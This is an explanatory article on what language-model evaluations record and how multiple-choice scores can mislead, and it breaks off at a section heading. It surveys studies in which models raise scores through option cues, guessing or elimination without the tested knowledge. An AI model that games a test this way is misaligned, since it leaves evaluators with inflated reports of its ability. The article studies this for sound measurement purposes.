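# What to record in an evaluation: multiple-choice answers, written text, token probabilities and response time

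## From a recorded response to a claim about ability

An evaluation gives a test-taker, either a person or a language model, a set of items and scores what the test-taker does. People treat the scores as evidence of a capability, meaning the knowledge or skill the evaluation is meant to measure. But an evaluation records only some of what a test-taker does on each item. An exam records the box a student ticked but not the hesitation before it. A benchmark for language models (a fixed set of items with a scoring rule) may record the text a model wrote, or only the probabilities used to generate that text. The recorded behaviour is called the response, and the choice of what to record limits what the score can mean.

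The question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" has four options: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The answer is nitrogen, which makes up about 78% of dry air. In Pew Research Center's *Public's Knowledge of Science and Technology* (2013), a survey of 1,006 US adults, only 20% identified nitrogen as the main gas. Among college graduates, 31% chose nitrogen and 31% chose oxygen. Oxygen is therefore a strong distractor, a wrong option that attracts people who hold a definite but mistaken belief.

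An evaluator could record at least four things about this item. The examples below are invented.

| Record | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Letter chosen | B | Whether the test-taker would have thought of nitrogen without seeing it, whether B was a guess, and how close A came |
| Written answer | "Mostly nitrogen, with about a fifth oxygen." | Which other answers nearly came out instead; and, if the answer is wrong, whether the knowledge is missing or only failed to surface |
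| Token probabilities | B 0.60, A 0.30, C 0.04, D 0.02, everything else 0.04 | What the model would write with no options in view, or after some reasoning |
| Time | 2.4 seconds | Whether the answer was right, and whether the speed came from knowledge or carelessness |

### Where token probabilities come from

Letters, written answers and times are familiar from tests of people. Token probabilities exist only for language models, and they also explain where a model's letters and written answers come from. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces text in a loop:

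1. Software splits the text so far, here the question and its options, into tokens.
2. The model processes those tokens and outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
3. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The results are all positive and add up to 1.
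4. A decoding rule picks one token.
5. Software adds that token to the text and the loop starts again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The decoding rule in step 4 affects which answer an evaluator sees. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so with the probabilities in the table it gives B on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability (settings such as temperature change the probabilities first), and would give B on about 60 runs in 100 and A on about 30. An evaluator who kept only the letter from one greedy run would record a correct answer but not that oxygen had half the probability of nitrogen.

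The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose a model that isn't shown the options gives "carbon" a probability of 0.04 as the first word of its answer, and then gives "dioxide" 0.95. The phrase has probability 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. Such products soon become tiny, so evaluators usually add logarithms instead. Here, −3.22 for "carbon" plus −0.05 for "dioxide" gives −3.27, the log-probability of the answer. Values nearer zero mean a more likely answer. Some researchers use the negative of this sum, called the surprisal, which is higher for less expected text.

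Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. That text becomes part of the input for every later token, so the same model can assign quite different probabilities to "nitrogen" before and after it reasons.

### Why a score is an inference

Evaluators can only infer capability from the four records. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences, and that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. Evaluators usually leave that theory unstated. For instance, when they average correct answers, as is common, they assume that every item is equally informative.

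One theory from the study of human testing illustrates this inference by giving each item two error rates. The slip probability *s* is the chance that a test-taker who has the required skills answers wrongly. The guess probability *g* is the chance that one who lacks them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut.

Suppose half of all test-takers know that nitrogen is the main gas and that, given four options, those who know it slip 5% of the time and the rest guess blindly, so *g* is 0.25. A test-taker who picks B then has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25), or 79%, chance of knowing the answer. If test-takers have to write the answer instead, suppose *g* falls to 0.02, because few people write "nitrogen" by luck, and *s* rises to 0.20, because some who know the fact will fail to recall it. A test-taker who writes the correct answer then has a 98% chance of knowing it. One who writes a wrong answer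 still has a 17% chance, compared with 6% for one who picks a wrong letter. On these assumptions, a correct written answer is stronger evidence of knowledge than a correct letter, but a wrong written answer is weaker evidence of ignorance than a wrong letter. The 0.25 is doubtful for this item, since people who believe the answer is oxygen are not guessing blindly, and their *g* would be lower.

Theories built for people generally treat errors as random noise that averages out over many items. Jo and Wilson point out that a language model's errors often shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the format of the prompt or the decoding settings. Adding more items of the same kind will not remove these errors.

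### From claim to item to response to score

Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and various co-authors developed in the early 2000s, is a method in educational testing for making such inferences explicit. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2003) explains it with an example modelled on large standardised tests such as the Graduate Record Examinations. The method treats a test as an argument, which *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) compares to a court case about a stolen red car. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft. The sighting is the data, and the claim is that the defendant stole the car. A warrant connects the two by giving a general reason why data of this kind bear on claims of this kind. There may also be alternative explanations, such as that a friend had lent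 the defendant a different red car.

The atmosphere item has the same structure. The claim is that the test-taker knows what air is mostly made of, and the data are that the test-taker chose B. The warrant is that people who know this usually choose B. Alternative explanations include that the test-taker guessed luckily or ruled out the other three gases for an irrelevant reason.

The design starts from the claim and works towards the item. A student model specifies what the test should measure. A task model describes the situations that will bring out relevant behaviour, including the form of the response, and an evidence model covers how to score that behaviour and combine the scores. Mislevy and Riconscente distinguish a work product, which is something the test-taker said, did or made, from an observable variable, which is a particular quality of it that the evaluator scores. In their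 example of an essay about a chemical process, the scorer looks at how the paragraphs fit together if the test is of writing, and at whether the account of the process is accurate if the test is of chemistry. Likewise, the response "Mostly nitrogen, with about a fifth oxygen" provides different evidence depending on whether the evaluator scores it for naming the right gas, getting the proportions right or using clear English.

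*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models almost unchanged, treating the model as the respondent, the prompt as the task and the output as the work product.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to benchmarks, using five modules. The capability module defines what the benchmark measures, and the content module supplies the pool of items. The adaptation module covers how evaluators prompt or fine-tune a model for the test. The assembly module selects the items to use. In the evidence module, evidence extraction turns the response to one item into a score or other variable, and evidence accumulation combines those results across items.

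Every part of the scheme serves validity, which Liu and colleagues define, following educational testing, as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a given use. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation rather than of the test itself. Answering B may be good evidence that someone can tell nitrogen from three other gases but poor evidence that they could explain what air is. An interpretation can fail because the test covers too little of the capability, or because something else, such as reading skill or familiarity with the format, affects the score.

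For each module, Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to describe their choices, justify them and support the justification with validity evidence. For evidence extraction, designers describe which responses the benchmark captures and how they turn into scores. The worksheet lists multiple-choice selections, long answers and response times for people, and generated text, token probabilities and running time for models. It also includes a question about how the designers decoded generated text. A designer using the atmosphere item might write, "We take the option letter with the highest probability and score it 1 if it is B." The justification might be that a model that has learned the answer will put most of its probability on B. Supporting this would require separate evidence, such as an experiment in which models that choose B also write "nitrogen" when the question is given without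 options.

### What benchmark designers actually report

Liu and colleagues applied their worksheet to the papers that introduced three well-known benchmarks. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions that real users asked. SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets to test general language understanding, and HELM, which is much broader, launched with 15 datasets. All three score responses with automatic metrics, such as exact match, which credits an answer only if it is identical to the reference, and ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. When the designers justified their choice of metric, they mostly said that it was "standard" or "default" for the task, or that they were following prior work. They seldom explained how the metric measured the capability in question.

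New metrics were little better justified. HELM's designers introduced a social bias metric that counts words associated with different demographic groups in a model's output and compares the counts with an even split. They described the word lists well, but Liu and colleagues found little argument for the choice of groups or for using an even split as the standard. Across the three benchmarks, the designers either described no validity evidence or left collecting it to later work.

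A conventional metric can be the right one. Exact match, for example, is hard to fault as a way to mark yes/no answers, even if the question is poor. The study also examined only the introductory papers of three benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 46.4% used free responses at least in part, 40.0% used multiple choice and 38.5% used short free responses of a few words. Exact match was by far the most common scoring method, used in 81.3%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

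The articles seem to do better on validity than the three case studies, since 53.4% of them presented some evidence. But Bean and colleagues applied a lenient standard, counting even designers' suggestions that their benchmark captured users' intentions better, which is closer to a justification than to support. Their percentages are also approximate, because chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52 where two reviewers coded the same article.

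### Four claims that "knows" can cover

A designer needs a definite claim before justifying a response, and "the model knows that nitrogen is the main gas" can mean at least four things. The test-taker may be able to recognise nitrogen as the answer among several options, or to produce it without seeing any options. A weaker claim is that the test-taker has the information, in memory or in a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), and some other question or context could bring it out even though this one does not. The most demanding claim is that the test-taker produces the answer fluently, meaning with little time or extra computation.

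*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether language models had stored a fact and whether they could answer ordinary questions about it. The study covered 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight sampled answers per question. Each question received a grade, which was the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. To test for storage, the model was given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had to either finish the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as "encoded" if the grade was above 0.5 on either task. It counted as "known" if the grade was above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two asking for the second entity in the source text and two asking in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a model may be able to say that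 Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had 95–98% of the facts encoded, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. Part of that gap, though probably not all of it, comes from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" after one success in two attempts but no longer counts as "known" after one failure in four, so chance variation alone produces some gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) instead checked whether a model's internal scoring ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In some cases, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one yet practically never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

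The difference between recognising and producing an answer is clearest in the reverse questions. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and all but one of the other models also did worse on reverse questions. When Calderon and colleagues offered the correct answer alongside three distractors, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice results would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Calderon and colleagues compare this to how people can often tell that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall, but do not claim that the underlying processes are alike.

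Fluency, the ability to answer straight away, is a separate matter. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering, those designed for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helped the models find what they had already stored. The frontier models could produce 10–20% of all facts only by reasoning first. A model that writes "nitrogen" after a few hundred tokens of reasoning can produce the answer, but the written answer alone is no evidence that it could have done so straight away.

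## Scoring multiple-choice answers and finding shortcuts

A multiple-choice answer looks like the easiest response to score, since the letter either matches the key or doesn't. That may be part of why so many benchmarks use the format. But a language model has no box to tick. It writes text, and the evaluator has to turn that text into a letter before comparing anything. A typical run has five steps:

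1. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the stem (the question without its options), the lettered options and an instruction about how to answer. Some prompts begin with a few solved examples.
2. The instruction either allows reasoning, as in "think step by step", or forbids it, as in "write only a single letter". Reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought before answering, may reason either way.
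3. The model writes its response.
4. Software extracts a letter from the response and compares it with the key.
5. The evaluator averages the results and may correct the average for guessing.

Some evaluators skip the writing and compare the probabilities of the letters instead.

### Correcting for guessing

A model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly probably knows fewer than 70% of the answers, because blind guessing alone would get 25% right. Let *K* be the share of questions the model knows and *k* the number of options. If the model gets every known question right and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy *A* is *K* + (1 − *K*)/*k*. Solving for *K* gives the correction for guessing:

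*K* = (*kA* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

With *A* = 0.70 and *k* = 4, *K* is (2.8 − 1)/3, or 0.60. Out of 100 questions, the model answered 60 correctly without guessing, guessed on the other 40, and got 10 of those right.

The formula sets the slip probability to 0 and the guess probability to 1/*k*, but real test-takers can depart from that in either direction. If the model can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, half of its guesses succeed, and a score of 70% means that it answered only 40% of the questions without guessing. If the wrong options mislead it so often that only 10% of its guesses succeed, the same score means that it answered 67% without guessing.

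The correction never changes the ranking of models that answered the same questions, since it rescales every score the same way. It is more useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 70% becomes 60% after correction on a test with four options, and 67% on a test with ten.

### Getting the letter out of the text

Extraction software usually searches the response for fixed patterns, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. The procedure in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in order, then sends the question and response to a small language model, whose extracted answer takes priority. Patterns are easy to get wrong. One that accepts any letter after "the answer is" would treat "the answer is argon" as choosing A, which in the atmosphere item is oxygen. *ABCD* (2026) describes the standard patterns for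 MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark. If the others fail, the last one takes the final capital letter from A to J that stands alone in the response, which could be the pronoun "I".

How much this matters depends on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. It compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a larger model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, pattern-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 percentage points and its ranking by about 18 places. Gemma-3 4B's score did not drop, and it rose six places. Responses in which the software found no answer accounted for only 0.5 points of Qwen's loss. The rest came from responses in which the software found an answer that didn't match the key. For example, a response ending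 "Final answer: B) nitrogen" could be marked wrong if the key is just "B".

Missing answers also occur in newer models. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), the rules found no letter in 6.0% of responses from Gemma-4-31B, 4.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4.0% from Qwen3.5-4B. Strict formats also cause problems outside multiple choice. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest with written linguistics problems, lightly cleaning up the format raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1.

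Reasoning makes extraction harder, because the answer letter sits in a longer text that may mention several options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people extract the intended answers from 1,000 responses by eight small models. Chance-corrected agreement between text patterns and the human readers was 0.98 when the prompt demanded a fixed format, but 0.84 when it invited reasoning. This drop was enough to hide a benefit of reasoning on a corrected version of MMLU, a four-option benchmark covering 57 subjects. When answers were extracted with patterns, average accuracy was 57.7% with the fixed format and 57.6% with reasoning. When they were extracted with a language model trained for the task, it was 58.0% and 60.3%.

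Model-based extraction also makes errors. One response collected by Molfese and colleagues says that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which is option A, but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers treated such contradictions as having no valid answer, but the better of two extraction models flagged only 1.9% of 1,000 similar cases that the researchers built. Extraction models may also answer the question themselves. When responses chose no option, the same model still returned a letter for 15–59% of the MMLU questions, depending on the wording, and at least 68% of those letters were correct. A model-based extractor can therefore turn a non-answer into a right answer, whereas patterns tend to mark right answers wrong. An evaluator can catch much of this by reporting how many responses yielded no letter and reading a sample of the rest.

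### Preference for a position

Even with perfect extraction, a model's choice can depend on the position of the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, once with every right answer at A, then once each at B, C and D. A model that chose by content alone would score the same on all four runs. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst runs, with reasoning modes switched off. The Chinese and Arabic columns come from a smaller sample of translated questions.

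| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, Chinese | Step by step, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but the trend among the others is uneven, and Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when it answers with a letter only. Reasoning reduces bias more consistently. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was even less biased in its full reasoning mode. A model with little bias in English can be more biased in other languages, as GPT-5.2 is in Chinese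 and Qwen3-32B is in Arabic.

A single bias score can also hide how a model behaves. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once at every letter. A model that always chooses nitrogen then picks each letter once. One that always chooses A picks a different gas each time. Only questions on which the model changes its mind can make the overall use of letters uneven, and this leads to an exact identity:

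unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes with the order, and the skew is the same standard deviation calculated for those questions alone. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions and spreads those answers 35%, 25%, 25% and 15% over A to D. Its skew is 0.071 and its unevenness is 0.028. A second model flips on 10% of questions, puts 74% of those answers on A and splits the rest equally among B, C and D. Its skew is 0.283, so its unevenness is also 0.028. Reordering the options could change the first model's accuracy by up to 40 points and the second's by at most 10.

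The two factors respond to different remedies. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, mostly by reading letter probabilities. Dividing out a model's general preference for each letter mainly reduced the skew. Combining a model's answers to a question with the options in one order and in reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly because the model settled on the same wrong option both times. They recommend reporting the flip rate and the skew alongside accuracy.

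Bias in where a test places its right answers can add to a model's bias towards certain letters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions seldom put the right answer at D, and that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to put it at B. If the model that wrote a test and the model that takes it favour the same letter, the score rises without any extra knowledge. Shuffling the options prevents this.

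### Answering without the question

A shortcut is a way to get the answer marked correct without using the capability being tested, and the options may provide one. To look for such shortcuts, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

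| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% | 91% |

These results show that the right options differ from the wrong ones in ways that a classifier can learn and apply to items it wasn't trained on. The differences probably come from how people and models write options. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using GPT-4-Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. This made blind guessing less likely to succeed but also gave a classifier more differences to detect. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B saw some of these items in its original training and remembered the answers. Chandak and colleagues also found above-chance accuracy with much smaller models such as DeBERTa, which makes memory less likely to be the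 whole explanation.

Known shortcuts are also hard to remove. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. After two researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer, its makers released a version with a single wrong option per question. The classifier still scored 83% on this version. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Models merely prompted with its options do worse than on the original, but the fine-tuned classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

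The 41% shows that a score on MMLU-Pro could be partly due to shortcuts, but not that models use these cues in an ordinary test. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work in which models did not depend on such cues for their high scores. The classifier learned the cues from labelled examples and had nothing else to go on, whereas a model under evaluation gets no such training and sees the question. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Even a strong cue may change few answers, because a model that knows the answer doesn't need the cue. Finding out whether shortcuts contribute to a model's score requires an experiment in which the model sees the question.

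### Options before or after reasoning

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran such experiments with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They kept the questions and correct answers the same and varied what the model saw and when:

- **Question only.** The model reasons and writes an answer.
- **Question and options together.** The model reasons with the options in view and then chooses.
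- **Options after reasoning.** The model reasons and answers without options, then sees them and gives a single letter.
- **Options only.** The model reasons about the options without knowing the question.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when shown the options than when shown only the question, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it scored 77% without the options.

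Some of this gain is ordinary guessing, which Raman and colleagues subtract with a measure they call exploitation. Let *A*_MC be accuracy with options in view and *A*_FT accuracy in free text. A model that knows only what it can produce in free text, and guesses blindly on the rest, would score 1/*k* + *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k* on the multiple-choice version. Exploitation is whatever it scores beyond that:

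*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in free text and 90% with four options. Guessing would raise its score from 60% to 70%, as in the earlier example. *E* is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.20, so 20 answers in every 100 are correct only because the model was given options, and blind guessing doesn't explain them.

"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this quantity. It includes working backwards from the options and using cues in their wording, but it also includes recognizing a correct answer that the model can't recall unaided, which Calderon and colleagues observed. *E* is therefore best read as the amount by which a multiple-choice score overstates what a model can produce without the options.

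Controlling when a model sees the options helps to separate these sources. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Some models wrote the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if either response was right. They also subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone. All but one of the models still did better when they could reason with the options in view. The comparison covered non-reasoning models and Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off for the final choice. Most reasoning models can't choose a letter without reasoning first, so they can still work from the options once they see them.

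Reasoning also helped when models saw the answer options without the question. Every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance.

#### "No other option is correct"

Raman and colleagues then changed the options so that eliminating wrong answers or spotting a familiar one would no longer be enough. In one question out of every *k*, they replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct". In the others, they replaced a wrong option with this phrase, so that its presence didn't reveal the answer. In the atmosphere item, replacing "nitrogen" leaves oxygen, carbon dioxide, argon and the new option. A test-taker who knows the answer is nitrogen should choose the new option, while one who relied on "nitrogen" looking familiar can no longer find it in the list.

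When models were given only the options, without the question, the change cut reasoning models' lead over non-reasoning models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time. Their reasoning often treated the missing question as a trick and the new option as the usual answer to trick questions.

Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they first answered the question without options and then reasoned about this altered set than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. The errors suggest that models chose the phrase too rarely, rather than being drawn to it as a distractor. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrongly chose another option in 42% of the cases where the phrase was right, but wrongly chose the phrase in only 6% of the cases where another option was right. Some of the 42% must be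 questions that the model couldn't answer in any format, so that figure doesn't measure shortcuts alone.

Adding harder distractors was less reliable. Most models got less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but the two Mistral models got more, and reasoning models kept a clear advantage on both. The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made. For example, a person who picks oxygen as the main gas in air probably believes that it is, but a model may have reached some other wrong answer and then picked oxygen as the nearest match.

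### How much of the gap comes from strict grading

Part of *E* could be an artefact, because *E* rises whenever the free-text grader rejects a right answer. Raman and colleagues used a strict grader that compares numbers after rounding and treats everything else as algebra, accepting an answer if its difference from the reference simplifies to zero. This works for 2(*x* + 1) and 2*x* + 2, but "nitrogen gas" would fail against "nitrogen". As printed in the paper, the code also treats a whole number as having one decimal place, so it would reject 12 when the reference is 12.4. The researchers removed questions whose reference answers the grader couldn't process, but the grader can still reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

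One check added the benefit of random guessing to the free-text scores, and nearly every model still did better with options. The other check covered questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. In about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, the model had chosen the option closest to its own wrong free-text answer. These cases would include some answers that were nearly right or badly rounded. Neither check measures how many correct paraphrases the grader rejected.

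Other studies suggest that the artefact is real but too small to explain the whole gap between formats. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a different rule-based grader understated accuracy on free-text mathematics by 5 to 15 points for most of the models whose results they break down, and by 30 for Llama-3 70B. If the model in the example above really got 70% right in free text instead of 60%, *E* would fall from 0.20 to 0.125. It would reach zero only if the true figure were 87%. Chandak and colleagues compared formats on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems that software can grade reliably, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored much higher on the multiple-choice version. Options therefore do raise scores, but probably by less than the 30 to 40 points that Raman and colleagues report.

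### What models do when they see only the options

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not necessarily cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined this by giving 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, telling them to use "any strategy necessary", and reading what they wrote. All the models beat chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Asking for reasoning improved accuracy without the question in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

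The researchers then sorted 180 reasoning texts from ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out statements that were false whatever the question, or guessed the missing question and answered it. The guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

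This means that solving an item without the question is weaker evidence of solving it without knowledge. Knowing that spiders don't eat grass is science knowledge, even if it is used to eliminate an option. Chandak and colleagues' classifier may also have used such knowledge on some of the items it got right.

The evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on this. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The checks show that the reasoning fits the choices, but not that it caused them. The researchers also could not rule out that models remembered some questions from training, though no guess reproduced an original question word for word.

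Whether such a strategy counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to show. Ruling out false statements is fair evidence that a model can recognise correct science, but poor evidence that it could have answered the question without seeing the options.

### When options lower the score

Options don't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In HiToM, one of the benchmarks it used, characters in stories move objects and sometimes deceive each other. The questions cover beliefs about beliefs, such as what one character thinks another thinks a third believes, up to four levels deep. The answers are places named in the story, so the researchers could remove the options and still grade without ambiguity.

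Without options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score in reasoning mode rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. The same Qwen model without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. An example question in the paper has 15 options. If that number is typical, *E* for DeepSeek-R1 is about −0.16, so its multiple-choice score understates how well it can answer without options.

Gong and colleagues attribute this to how the models reasoned. With options in view, the models often searched for reasons to support one candidate after another instead of following the story step by step. The limit on response length may also have contributed. The study generally capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If checking 15 options made responses longer, some may have reached the cap before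 giving an answer. Qwen3-8B also improved, to 70.6%, when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

Having models reason before seeing the options also raised scores on HiToM, but not on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks. The questions in those two are more open, such as why one child smiles at another, and a sensible answer may match none of the options. The options therefore help define the task, and removing them changes what the test measures.

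### Repairing the format

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that evaluators overuse multiple choice but should keep it. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations involve judging or comparing answers, while 71% of the tasks reported for GPT-4 at its launch were multiple choice. They also doubt that choosing an answer is a good substitute for writing one. Still, the format suits reading comprehension, objective facts and tasks that consist of choosing, such as ranking search results. It is also cheap and repeatable, whereas ratings of open-ended responses are hard to scale and easy to game.

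Most of their repairs come from educational testing, and several deal with how people write the questions. Published checklists for exam writers include checks that a question has exactly one right answer, clear wording and options of the same kind. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example of what happens when the options differ in kind. The question was which of four things best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and still chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

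A related repair is to have the same person or model write all the options in the same way. HellaSwag combined answers written by people with distractors written by a model, and without the question, models score higher on it than on any other benchmark known to Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber. The GoldenSwag result suggests that a designer should train a new classifier after any such repair, because removing one cue can leave others.

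Contrast sets directly test whether a model uses the question. Each set pairs two questions that have identical options but different answers. One pair offers "the sun" and "rain" for both "Some aerosols can decrease temperatures by blocking what?" and "Which of the following increases moisture?" A model that uses only the options has no basis for answering the two differently, and giving the same answer twice gets exactly one right. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right therefore gives no credit for repeating an answer.

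Other fixes change the scoring. Under negative marking, a wrong answer loses points and a blank scores zero. With four options and a penalty of one third of a point, a blind guess gains 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0 on average, so guessing is no better than leaving a blank. A test-taker who can rule out two options gains a third of a point on average by guessing, and so should still guess. In elimination scoring, test-takers cross out wrong options until they are unsure. In probability scoring, they state their confidence in each option. Both methods give credit for partial knowledge, which can't be seen from a single letter. Exam boards seldom use such rules because the rules can make students anxious, but the paper sets this concern aside for language models.

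Item response theory helps find bad questions after the test. It jointly estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. If weaker models do better on a question than stronger ones, its answer key or wording is probably faulty, and the designer can drop it. The share of models that answer correctly would not reveal this, because it is the same whether only the best model or only the worst model gets the question right.

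The last fix keeps the options but asks the model to justify its choice. Evaluators can then spot a gap in knowledge when the model justifies a right answer badly, and they can give partial credit for a well-argued wrong answer when more than one answer is defensible. But they also have to grade the justifications, which removes some of the simplicity that makes multiple choice attractive.

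## Choosing versus writing an answer in tests of people

Multiple choice was invented to make grading simple. Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, traces the format to Frederick Kelly, an American educator who complained in a 1914 dissertation that teachers' marks were too subjective and took too long. Kelly wanted questions whose answers were either completely right or wrong, so that graders would agree and work fast, and he published such a test as *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915). Speed mattered because US secondary schools had grown from 200,000 students in 1890 to more than 1.5 million, according to The Japan Times' *Model T testing in the Internet age* (2011). Researchers have been asking ever since whether people who choose the right answer could also have written it.

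### How closely the formats agree

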